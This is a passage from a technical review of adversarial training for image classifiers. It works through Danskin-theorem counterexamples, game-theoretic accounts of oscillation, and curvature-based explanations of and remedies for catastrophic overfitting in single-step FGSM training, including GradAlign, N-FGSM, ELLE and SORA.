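Volkan Cevher, who worked on the counterexample with Latorre, presents it in a course lecture, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023). The model has one weight $\theta$, the attacker chooses $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and the loss is $\theta\delta$, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$ every perturbation gives a loss of zero, so every perturbation is optimal. If the attack procedure returns $\delta=1$, the weight gradient is 1, and an update with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weight to $-\eta$. This raises the worst-case loss from 0 to $\eta$. A smaller learning rate makes the increase smaller but does not prevent it.

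In the previous example, $\theta=0$ is already the best possible weight, so no update could have helped. Adding a second weight makes improvement possible. Let the loss be $2\delta\theta_1+\theta_2$, which makes the worst-case loss $2|\theta_1|+\theta_2$, and start with both weights at zero. The attack $\delta=1$ is again optimal, and its gradient is $(2,1)$. The update leads to $(-2\eta,-\eta)$, where the worst-case loss is $4\eta-\eta=3\eta$. Updating with the gradient at an optimal attack therefore increased the worst-case loss, although lowering $\theta_2$ alone by $\eta$ would have reduced it to $-\eta$.

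Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near-ties cause similar trouble. If the same example starts at $\theta_1=0.01$ instead, $\delta=1$ is the only optimal attack and the update does point downhill. But the update lowers the worst-case loss only if the learning rate is below about 0.013. A larger step crosses the kink at $\theta_1=0$ and ends at a higher loss than it started with.

Near-ties do seem to be common. Mądry and colleagues found distant peaks of almost equal height, and slides by Cevher, in *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, similarly show optimised perturbations that stay well apart while their losses cluster far above the loss on the clean image. This pattern is reassuring about the strength of a single attack, but the corollary can fail when such near-ties occur. Whether it does depends on whether the weight gradients of the tied attacks oppose each other, and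 the distance between two perturbations cannot establish that. Training also averages gradients over a batch of images, so a conflict on one image may hardly affect the update.

Classical optimisation also provides a counterargument for losses that are convex (bowl-shaped) in the weights. For such a loss, the gradient at any optimal attack is a *subgradient* of the worst-case loss. Subgradient steps can raise the loss temporarily, but they still approach the minimum if the learning rate shrinks suitably. In the one-weight example, the weight moves back and forth across zero in smaller and smaller steps. This guarantee does not apply to deep networks, because their losses are not convex, but it shows that an occasional step that raises the loss need not ruin training.

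To allow for attacks that are not optimal, Mądry and colleagues suggested shrinking the set of allowed perturbations to a region where the attack's local peak is the highest point. They can then apply the corollary within that region, but it has the same gap there. For networks with non-smooth components, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version of Danskin's theorem, which still needs at least one optimal attack. If training uses a non-optimal attack instead, the computed direction can be zero, so gradient descent stops even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

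### Combining several attacks

Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction or DDi, uses many attacks on the same inputs. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which considers the method for text classifiers, describes the main step as finding the best weighted combination of the attacks' gradients. If the $M$ attacks have weight gradients $g_1,\dots,g_M$, one way to write the problem is

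$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i g_i\Big\|\qquad\text{with }\alpha_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

The weights then move against the resulting vector. If that vector is not zero, a small enough step lowers the loss under all $M$ attacks. In the two-weight example, the attacks $\delta=1$ and $\delta=-1$ have gradients $(2,1)$ and $(-2,1)$. The shortest combination takes half of each and gives $(0,1)$, so the update lowers $\theta_2$ and leaves $\theta_1$ unchanged. The guarantee is only approximate in a network, where a finite sample of imperfect attacks has to represent all the optimal ones. With $M$ separate K-step attacks, the method also needs about $M(K+1)$ passes per update instead of $K+1$.

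On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi increased robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages, and that it was more stable. They used smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which is close to the setting the theorem assumes. In further runs, they added back batch normalisation, momentum and ReLU, the common activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and has a kink at zero. With ReLU and batch normalisation together, PGD training still did better, and they conceded that current theory could not explain why.

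This is a large concession, because networks with ReLU and batch normalisation are the usual choice in practice. Cevher also says in the lecture that in practice "the lack of descent does not seem to matter." Cevher's slides list as an open question whether a well-tuned DDi would help against catastrophic overfitting. The counterexample refutes a proof that practitioners relied on, but no experiment links the error to the collapse of a real network.

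### A learner that never settles

Balcan and colleagues studied adversarial training as a repeated zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In each round, the attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current model, and the learner then finds the best model for the perturbed data.

Balcan and colleagues use a linear classifier with a hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x)$, and a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on large weights. Given the label $y$, the features are independent and each feature $x_i$ has mean $y\mu_i$, so its mean has opposite signs in the two classes. They call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, because the attacker can then push its mean to zero or past it.

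Take a single feature with mean $0.1y$ and a budget of ε = 0.3. Assume also that $\lambda=1$ and that the feature's values vary little enough for the hinge loss never to reach zero. If the attacked mean is $my$, the learner's loss is $1-wm+\tfrac12w^2$, so its best weight is simply $w=m$. Suppose the weight starts out positive:

1. The attacker shifts the feature by $-0.3y$ to hurt a positive weight. The attacked mean is $-0.2y$, and the learner's best weight becomes −0.2.
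2. The attacker now shifts the feature by $+0.3y$ to hurt a negative weight. The attacked mean is $0.4y$, and the learner's best weight becomes 0.4.
3. The weight is positive again, and the two moves repeat forever.

Against a fresh attack, the weight of 0.4 has a loss of 1.16 and the weight of −0.2 has a loss of 1.10, including the penalty. A weight of zero, which ignores the feature, has a loss of 1. The learner never chooses zero, because each attack leaves a pattern in the data that looks worth learning. (Averaging the two weights gives 0.1, with a loss of 1.025, which hints at why averaging can help.)

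In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own move. In this example, the learner's equilibrium weight is zero, and the attacker shifts the feature by $-0.1y$, using only a third of its budget. This shift makes the feature's mean zero, which leaves nothing to learn from it. When the weight is zero, any shift is equally good for the attacker, but a full-budget attack would push the mean past zero and give the learner a reason to change its weight. Balcan and colleagues proved that their game always has such an equilibrium, that the learner's weights in it are unique, and that those weights are zero for every non-robust feature.

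Balcan and colleagues also proved that the sign flip is general. If a non-robust feature has a positive weight in one round, its weight in the next round is zero or negative, and vice versa. The weights could therefore converge only if those on non-robust features shrank to zero. They ruled this out for a family of distributions with one robust feature and many non-robust ones. Their proof requires bounded variances, a budget more than twice the mean of each non-robust feature, enough non-robust features, and a large enough penalty $\lambda$.

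Balcan and colleagues ran a synthetic test with one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 non-robust features, each with mean $0.01y$ and standard deviation 0.01. Each non-robust feature alone predicts the label about 84% of the time, and together they predict it almost perfectly. With a perturbation budget of 0.02, alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% robust accuracy. The researchers also trained a classifier by putting the formula for the worst-case perturbation directly into the loss and minimising the result, which they call optimal adversarial training. That classifier scored 70% on both measures, as expected if it relied almost entirely on the robust feature.

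They repeated the comparison on MNIST, training a linear classifier to distinguish 0s from 1s with a budget of 64/255. After ten rounds, optimal adversarial training reached about 80% robust accuracy and alternating training about 20%. The alternating classifier's weights also kept changing almost three times as much between rounds as those of the optimally trained classifier.

### How far the weights move between attacks

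These experiments used five gradient steps on the weights for each new attack. When Balcan and colleagues varied this number on MNIST, the two methods had similar robust accuracy with one step per attack. With two steps, the robust accuracy of alternating training fell by 10%, and with three by almost 20%. The agreement at one step, which surprised them, follows from the algebra. The weight gradient of the hinge loss with the perturbation held fixed is $-yx+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$ wherever the loss is positive, and differentiating the worst-case formula gives the same expression. Alternating training with one step per attack is therefore gradient descent on the worst-case loss, at least for a linear model.

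In the one-feature example, if the learner takes a single step with a learning rate of 0.1 after each attack, the weight falls from 0.4 towards zero and then fluctuates between about −0.02 and 0.04. A smaller learning rate narrows this range.

Standard adversarial training makes one weight update per attack, so it is much closer to the one-step case than to the game of complete best responses. The theorem is therefore a much weaker explanation of ordinary training runs. It remains relevant to methods that reuse an attack for many updates, and perhaps to training with large learning rates, where a single step can move the weights far past the point where the attack was worst.

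*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist when both the classifier and the attacker can randomize their moves. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the result does not directly apply to it. But training does not strictly need an equilibrium. Because the attacker moves after seeing the weights, it is enough to find weights with a low worst-case loss, even if training against any single fixed attack would move the learner away from them.

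According to Cevher's slides, deciding whether a min-max problem has a solution is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method for all cases is known or expected, and gradient methods can settle into loops that contain no solution. These methods usually move both players in small steps, which spiral outwards in the game $\theta\delta$ when $\delta$ has no limit. Adversarial training instead computes a fresh attack for each batch. In the same game with a budget of 1, $\theta$ then moves back and forth across zero, overshooting by no more than the learning rate.

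*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) argues that earlier theory of this kind covers only toy models and players whose abilities stay fixed. It proposes a game in which the balance between the players changes during training, and uses it to argue that robust overfitting occurs because the model memorises non-robust features after the learning rate drops.

### Giving attacker and defender different objectives

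In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) attribute the problem to what the two players optimise. The aim is to reduce classification errors. But Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), explains that an error count jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient. In standard training, both players therefore optimise the cross-entropy loss instead.

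This replacement is sound for the defender. A classifier that is wrong gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A loss below $\ln 2$ therefore guarantees a correct answer. The attacker has no matching guarantee, because a high cross-entropy does not imply an error.

Cevher's lecture illustrates this with a picture of a dog and four possible classes. One perturbation gives the dog a probability of 0.49 and the cat 0.51. Another gives the dog 0.26 and the other classes 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first causes an error, but its cross-entropy is 0.71 and the second's is 1.35, so an attacker that maximises cross-entropy would choose the second.

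Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise a margin instead, namely the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class. A positive margin is an error by definition. Their algorithm, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), works as follows:

1. For each wrong class $j$, search for the perturbation that maximises the margin of $j$ over the correct class.
2. Keep the perturbation with the largest margin of all.
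3. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on that perturbed input.

The game is no longer zero-sum, since the attacker maximises a margin while the defender minimises cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues proved that an exact solution of the attacker's problem also maximises the classification error. In a deep network the search is approximate, so the guarantee does not fully hold in practice. Targeting every wrong class also multiplies the computation. On CIFAR-10, nine ten-step attacks and one update take 91 passes, compared with 11 for PGD-10 training.

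Cevher's lecture gives the following robust accuracies on CIFAR-10. "Best" means the best checkpoint of a run and "last" means the final one. APGD is one of the self-tuning versions of PGD used in AutoAttack.

| Training method | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.6% | 1.5% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| PGD-10 | 46.7% | 39.9% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 44.0% | 43.2% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
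| BETA, 10 steps | 45.7% | 45.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 50.0% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

BETA's main advantage is that its robustness lasts. With ten attack steps, its best checkpoint is no more robust than that of PGD-10 training. But when tested with PGD-10, PGD-10 training loses 6.8 points by the end of the run, while BETA loses only 0.3. When tested with APGD, PGD-10 training loses just 1.7 points. The last PGD-trained network also scores higher against APGD than against PGD-10, although APGD should be the stronger attack, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

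These results suggest that alternation is not the only cause of instability. BETA alternates between attack and update exactly as PGD training does, yet its robustness hardly declines. The attacker's objective therefore seems to matter, though the comparison does not show how changing it prevents the decline. The comparison also does not test for catastrophic overfitting, because none of the BETA runs in the lecture's table used a one-step attack.

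### When training provably converges

Several proofs show that alternating training can succeed. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proves convergence for very wide networks, including deep ones. The required width grows polynomially with the depth and the input dimension. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, the proof does not need a step that keeps the weights within a fixed region. Together with a proof that suitable robust networks exist, the convergence result shows that training reaches a small worst-case loss on the training data.

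*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) extends such a guarantee to two-layer ReLU networks, assuming the training examples are suitably separated. Training then reaches a small robust training loss in polynomial time. However, the required width is exponential in $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ measures the separation, so the network must be extremely wide when examples of different classes lie close together. The paper leaves deeper ReLU networks for future work.

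Both proofs rely on extremely wide networks with particular random starting weights. In such networks the weights barely move during training, and the outputs are almost linear in the weights. The worst-case loss is then close to convex, and an uphill step of the kind Latorre and colleagues found need not raise the loss permanently. This reconciles the proofs with the counterexample, but it means they imply less about networks of ordinary width, whose weights move much further. The proofs also assume that an optimal attack is available at every step, so they cannot explain what happens when a one-step attack fails.

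A NeurIPS 2023 analysis of two-layer networks drops several of these assumptions. It holds for any width and any starting weights, gives the number of PGD steps the attack needs to come close to optimal, and bounds the robust error on new data as well as the loss on the training set. But it assumes that a linear classifier could separate the data, which is a strong restriction for photographs.

The attack in that analysis also maximises a different loss from the one the learner minimises. If $z$ is the margin of the correct class and $\ell(z)$ the learner's loss, the attacker maximises the reflected loss $-\ell(-z)$. With two classes, both losses are highest where the margin is lowest, so they have the same optimal attack. But when the classifier is confidently right, the learner's loss is nearly flat, while the reflected loss is steep enough to give PGD a useful gradient. As in Robey and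 colleagues' work, the guarantee depends on choosing the attacker's objective separately from the defender's.

### Oscillation and sudden collapse

The alternating game explains oscillation well. Weights on features that the attacker can reverse need not settle at a fixed value, and too large a step against the latest attack can raise the worst-case loss. This explanation also implies that instability should increase with how far the weights move between attacks, as it did in Balcan and colleagues' experiment.

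This view explains catastrophic overfitting much less well. The cycle in the one-feature example begins in the first round and stays the same size, so it does not explain why a network would train well for many epochs and then lose its robustness within one. Single-step and multi-step training alternate in the same way, with one weight update per attack, yet in the CIFAR-10 results above FGSM training collapsed while PGD-10 training only declined. The counterexample applies to optimal attacks, so it gives no reason to expect weaker attacks to cause more trouble.

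The collapsed network also doesn't fit the pattern of a cycle, in which each new attack makes images harder for the current model to classify. The final FGSM-trained network in Cevher's lecture classified 94.2% of FGSM examples correctly, compared with 75.4% of clean images and 1.5% of PGD-10 examples. The training attack was making images easier to classify, so it was no longer even an approximate best response.

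## The view that the training attack fails on a curved loss

FGSM bases its whole step on a single gradient, which works only if the gradient points in much the same direction along the step. According to the curvature view, collapse begins when the gradient's direction changes too much for this to work. The attack then produces inputs that are no harder than the originals, and the network trains on those while more damaging inputs remain within the perturbation budget. That would explain how a collapsed network can classify FGSM examples more accurately than clean images. The alternating game does not explain this.

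### When one step is enough

Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which the gradient changes from place to place. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,\qquad \nabla_x L(x+\delta)\approx g+H\delta$$

If the loss is linear, $H$ is zero and FGSM is the strongest possible attack, as it was for the linear classifier, raising the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. FGSM is also the strongest attack within the budget if every component of the gradient keeps its sign throughout it, because moving any pixel value towards its FGSM position then never lowers the loss. The attack can fail once $H\delta$ is large enough to reverse some of those signs. Larger budgets make this more likely, because doubling $\varepsilon$ doubles the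 linear term but quadruples the quadratic one.

After a step of size $t$ along the FGSM direction $p=\operatorname{sign}(g)$, the loss is about $L(x)+t\|g\|_1+\tfrac12t^2\,p^{\top}Hp$. If $p^{\top}Hp$ is negative, the loss peaks at $t^*=-\|g\|_1/(p^{\top}Hp)$ and then falls, so a longer step can raise the loss less than a shorter one.

Suppose there are two classes and the loss along this direction is $0.4+0.28t-0.04t^2$, with $t$ in intensity levels. Extending the initial slope of 0.28 over a budget of eight levels predicts a loss of 2.64, but the actual loss there is 0.08, lower than the clean image's 0.4. The loss peaks at 0.89, at 3.5 levels. With two classes, a loss above $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) means an error, so the network misclassifies the image between about 1.3 and 5.7 levels but classifies it correctly at zero and at eight. PGD with steps of two levels moves to 2 and then to 4, and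 finds the error on the first step. FGSM training uses only the point at eight levels, where the loss is so low that there is almost nothing to correct.

### Gradient alignment and the single filter

Much of the evidence for this view comes from *Understanding and improving fast adversarial training*, in which Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured *gradient alignment*. This is the cosine in the GradAlign penalty, averaged over images and random points within the budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and is close to 0 if the gradients at an image and at the random points around it are nearly perpendicular.

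They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so one step raised the loss almost as much as many steps did. Around epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

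Training must create this curvature, because a new network has little of it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a single-layer convolutional network with random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5 if it has enough filters and the image has enough patches. They measured an alignment of about 0.85 in the untrained residual network. This low initial curvature explains why FGSM training works at first.

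To see what changes, they trained a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer and four filters, and it collapsed too. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise, and its weights had grown far larger than those of the others. Setting that filter to zero raised the network's alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about what it was before the collapse.

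This happens because of the ReLU after the filter. The filter's output is negative on most patches of a clean image, so the ReLU sets it to zero and those patches contribute nothing to the gradient. A little noise makes the output positive on nearly half of the patches. For a single filter whose outgoing weights are all the same size, the alignment is the number of patches active both with and without noise, divided by the square root of the product of the two counts. If 4 of 100 patches are active on the clean image and 50 are active with noise, the alignment is at most $4/\sqrt{4\times50}$, or 0.28. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse of deep networks, so it is unclear how far this mechanism extends.

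Andriushchenko and Flammarion also used curvature to explain why a random start helps. They showed that starting at random and clipping makes perturbations shorter on average, and the linear approximation is better over short distances. With the recommended step of 1.25ε, the typical change is about 7 levels per pixel value instead of 8. Plain FGSM with a step of 7 levels and no randomness reached 45.4% robust accuracy with early stopping, compared with 45.6% for the random-start method and 36.4% for FGSM with the full step. Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps by making the training examples more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD-10 perturbation to a corner of the budget, where each pixel value has moved by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10, so training does not need examples from the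 interior of the budget.

Shortening the perturbation with a random start only delays the collapse to larger perturbation budgets. In the CIFAR-10 runs, it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. GradAlign instead reduces the curvature of the loss by penalising low gradient alignment during training. With GradAlign, FGSM training did not collapse even at 32/255, or in runs of up to 200 epochs. This is stronger evidence for the curvature explanation than the simultaneous drop in alignment and robustness, because the researchers reduced the curvature and this prevented the collapse.

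### Errors between the image and its adversarial example

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, found the failure along the FGSM direction itself. For each image that a network classifies correctly both unaltered and after the full FGSM step, they checked 100 points between the two versions. *Distortion* is the share of these images that the network misclassifies at one or more of those points, as in the example above.

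They then followed a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 that used FGSM with a random start. Distortion appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy under PGD collapsed. Around epoch 45 the distortion disappeared and robustness came back, but after about epoch 72 the distortion returned and robustness was lost, both permanently. Training with two-step PGD produced no distortion.

Part of this match in timing is true by definition, since an image with an error inside the budget is not robust. The location of the errors is more informative, because they lie on the line that the training attack follows, at distances it skips. PGD perturbations also became smaller during the collapse, as one would expect if the weak points had moved closer to the image. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) similarly found that small perturbations fool a collapsed network more easily than large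 ones. The paper suggests that the decision boundary has formed a new pocket around the training examples.

Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed size of the step, not its direction. Their method tests several evenly spaced points along the usual FGSM direction and trains on the nearest one that fools the network. If none does, it uses the full step. Each test takes a forward pass, and the method cannot find errors that lie off the line.

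Some images seem to make the problem worse than others. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) grouped CIFAR-10 images by the size of their input gradients and trained on each group separately. As the step size increased, training collapsed first on the groups with large gradients. The paper therefore proposes ATAS, a method that gives each image its own step size and uses smaller steps for images with larger gradients.

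### Noise, linearity penalties and the choice of norm

If shorter perturbations were the whole reason that random starts help, adding more noise and leaving out the clipping should do harm. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found the opposite. Their method, N-FGSM, moves the image to a random point and takes a full FGSM step from there:

$$x_{\text{aug}}=x+\eta,\qquad x_{\text{adv}}=x_{\text{aug}}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_{\text{aug}},y)\big)$$

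Each component of $\eta$ is uniform between $-k$ and $k$, with $k=2\varepsilon$ and $\alpha=\varepsilon$ by default. The method does not clip the result back to the budget, so with a budget of 8/255 a pixel value can move by up to 24 levels. If the noise and the gradient's sign are independent, the typical change is about 12 levels, compared with about 7 for the clipped random start.

Clipping matters because it undoes part of the attack. Suppose the noise raises a pixel value by 6 levels and the gradient step then adds another 10. Clipping the total change to 8 leaves only 2 levels from the gradient step, so most of the perturbation is noise. Without clipping, the network always trains on a full adversarial step.

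N-FGSM needs enough noise for its step size. With noise of $k=\varepsilon$, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a step of 1.5ε gave 0%. Larger steps without noise also ended at 0%. With the default noise, N-FGSM avoided collapse at nearly all the budgets de Jorge and colleagues tried, whereas Kim and colleagues' method still collapsed in some of their tests.

These results contradict the claim that noise helps only by shortening the perturbation, but they fit the broader curvature view. At the end of training, the loss surface of N-FGSM networks looked as smooth as that of GradAlign networks, while the surface of FGSM networks was distorted, with or without the usual random start. A plausible reason is that N-FGSM spreads the training points over a wide region around each image. A narrow dip in the loss at one distance then no longer lowers the training loss much,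 so training is less likely to produce one.

ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, penalises curvature directly. As Teymourian and colleagues describe it, the method picks two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ within the budget and a point $x_c=(1-s)x_a+s\,x_b$ on the line between them, with $s$ random between 0 and 1. The penalty is

$$\Big|L(x_c)-(1-s)L(x_a)-s\,L(x_b)\Big|^2$$

This is zero for a linear loss. For a quadratic loss, the quantity inside the bars is $-\tfrac12s(1-s)(x_a-x_b)^{\top}H(x_a-x_b)$, so the penalty measures curvature along a random line. The penalty uses loss values instead of gradients, which avoids GradAlign's double backpropagation. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also penalises departures from linearity, and the networks trained this way showed none of the distorted intervals that FGSM training produced.

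The right strength for such a penalty depends on the data. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests, increasing ELLE's penalty from 1,000 to 16,000 lowered accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 from 45.1% to 40.7%. On PathMNIST, a dataset of microscope images of colorectal tissue, the same change raised accuracy from 40.5% to 44.2%.

One can also change the shape of the perturbation. FGSM moves a pixel value by the full ε even if its gradient is almost zero, although the sign of such a small gradient is the most likely to flip along the way. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, replace the per-pixel limit with a limit on the perturbation's $\ell^p$ norm, for which the one-step attack is

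$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)\left(\frac{|g|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

At $p=2$ this is the ordinary gradient rescaled to length ε, and as $p$ grows it approaches FGSM. The three-input classifier from the start of this report has weights $(2,-0.2,-1)$, so its gradient is smallest for the second input. With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves that input by 0.1, the attack with $p=32$ by about 0.09, and the attack with $p=2$ by only 0.009.

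Mehouachi and Jabari found that a low $p$ prevents collapse but gives less robustness, while values of 32 and above only delay collapse. They therefore set $p$ according to how concentrated the gradient is, measured by the participation ratio $(\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2)^2$. This ratio is roughly the number of pixel values that carry the gradient, and ranges from 1 to 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. When few values carry the gradient, the method lowers $p$ so that it does not change thousands of values by the full step based on almost no information.

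They got this idea from a run in which $\ell^2$ training stayed stable while FGSM training collapsed. But the $\ell^2$ perturbations in that run were about 14 times shorter in total length, which could explain the difference even if concentration played no role. Their theory also assumes that the loss becomes convex around each image during training. If the loss were convex throughout the budget, a full FGSM step would always raise it by at least the predicted $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. The intervals that Kim and colleagues found could not exist in that case, so the assumption must fail on the images where the one-step attack fails.

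### Overfitting to a fixed step size

Teymourian and colleagues call the dip in the loss *epsilon overfitting*. A network that trains on perturbations of one fixed size can lower its loss at that distance without lowering it at shorter distances. They tested a collapsed CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at several step sizes. It classified 38% of the images correctly at 3 levels, 91% at 5, and 58% at 9. Its accuracy under PGD was below 0.2% at each of these budgets. Networks trained with a larger ε were most accurate at larger steps, which links the dip to the size of the training step.

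This also suggests how a collapse could reinforce itself. An FGSM example that lands in the dip has a lower loss than the clean image, and training on it can deepen the dip. To break this cycle, the attack has to detect when it has overshot.

Their measure for this is the low-cost cosine described earlier, between the gradients at the two ends of the attack step. They call it PertAlign:

$$\text{PertAlign}=\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x'),\ \nabla_x L(x'+\delta)\big),\qquad x'=x+\eta$$

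The random start is $\eta$ and the attack step is $\delta=\alpha v$, usually with $v=\operatorname{sign}(g)$. Gradient alignment looks in a random direction, but PertAlign looks in the direction of the attack, where the loss tends to curve more. For a small step, Teymourian and colleagues proved that

$$1-\text{PertAlign}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\big\|h_{\perp g}\big\|^2,\qquad h=\frac{Hv}{\|g\|}$$

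Here $h_{\perp g}$ is the part of $h$ perpendicular to the gradient. The step changes the gradient from $g$ to about $g+\alpha Hv$. The part of this change parallel to $g$ alters only the gradient's length, while the perpendicular part rotates it by an angle of about $\alpha\|h_{\perp g}\|$. The cosine of a small angle $\omega$ is about $1-\omega^2/2$.

PertAlign therefore misses curvature that only shortens the gradient. In the one-dimensional example it stays at 1 all the way to the peak and then switches to −1. To choose a step size, Teymourian and colleagues use a related ratio that does register the shortening. The slope of the loss along $p$ is $\|g\|_1$ at the start of the step and $p^{\top}g'$ at the end, where $g'$ is the new gradient. If the loss is quadratic, the slope changes at a constant rate and reaches zero at

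$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-p^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1}$$

In the example, the slope is 0.28 at the start and −0.36 after the full step of eight levels. The formula gives $8/(1+1.29)=3.5$ levels, which is where the loss peaks.

Their training method, SORA, applies this rule as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget and compute the input gradient.
2. For each pixel value, draw a step size at random between 0 and the current $\alpha^*$, and move by that amount along the gradient's sign. Clip only to the valid range of colours.
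3. Run one backward pass on the result. It supplies both the weight gradient for the update and the new input gradient $g'$.
4. Add the ratio $p^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1$ to a moving average $v$, giving each new batch a weight of 5%.
5. For later batches, set $\alpha^*$ to $\alpha_0/(1-v)$ or to the cap of 2ε, whichever is smaller. If $v$ is 1 or more, use the cap.

All images in a batch share the same step size, which comes from earlier batches. Teymourian and colleagues defend this by arguing that collapse affects all images together, although the ATAS results suggest that some groups of images are more prone to it than others.

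SORA also replaces the measured step $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant, $\alpha_0=0.02$, or about 5 levels. Teymourian and colleagues write that this does not affect the proof, but in the example it would make the rule choose 2.2 levels instead of 3.5. The smaller step is still damaging, so SORA may work well as a heuristic without finding the best step. The constant also determines when the rule takes effect. At a budget of 8/255, the step falls below its cap only when $v$ is below about 0.68.

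On CIFAR-10, SORA's step size stayed at its cap after a few early batches. The method's success there must therefore come from the random start and random step sizes, and it is little evidence about the value of adapting to curvature. On PathMNIST, SORA adjusted the step constantly. Removing the adaptive step cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%, whereas removing the random step sizes made almost no difference (45.4%). Random step sizes therefore do not seem essential when the step already adapts.

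The table gives mean accuracy under AutoAttack for an 18-layer residual network. SORA used the same settings throughout. The budget was 3/255 for TissueMNIST, which contains greyscale images of kidney cells, and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 42.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
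| GradAlign | 42.5% | 20.7% | 14.8% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| N-FGSM | 44.0% | 21.8% | 15.8% | 1.9% | 48.2% |
| ELLE | 40.6% | 19.7% | 14.3% | 34.6% | 42.7% |
| SORA | 43.8% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 35.5% | 47.1% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 42.3% | 20.7% | 14.8% | 40.8% | 46.8% |

Among the one-step methods in the table, only ELLE and SORA kept substantial robustness on every dataset, and SORA was more robust than ELLE on each. N-FGSM was slightly more robust than SORA on all of them except PathMNIST, where it lost nearly all robustness. SORA usually classified more clean images correctly than N-FGSM, including 84.9% on PathMNIST compared with N-FGSM's 74.9%. In a single run on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA's accuracy was 57.3% on clean images and 18.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.4% and 15.5% for N-FGSM.

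Teymourian and colleagues' claim that SORA consistently matches or beats the best fast methods is too strong. With a wide residual network on Tiny-ImageNet, SORA reached 14.3% under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM reached 16.6%. With another architecture on PathMNIST, SORA reached 34.8% and ELLE 39.9%. PathMNIST is also not an independent test of the fixed settings, because they used it to choose $\alpha_0$ and the weight of the moving average. Raising $\alpha_0$ from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered accuracy under PGD-10 on PathMNIST from 45.6% to 19.9%, probably because the step would then shrink only when $v$ fell below about 0.2. The results on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet-100 and TissueMNIST are better evidence that the settings transfer, since they come from first runs without further tuning.

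### Is curvature the cause or a symptom?

Curvature explains why the attack fails, but not why training makes the loss curved. Another change in the network might cause both the curvature and the drop in robustness.

Sivashankar and Selvam (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, tested whether low gradient alignment always comes with collapse. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 16/255. Robustness to PGD-10 kept rising long after alignment had fallen. Robustness declined later in training but then recovered, even though alignment was almost zero by then. With GradAlign, robustness did not decline. They concluded that keeping the loss close to linear is probably sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary, and that researchers should look for another primary cause.

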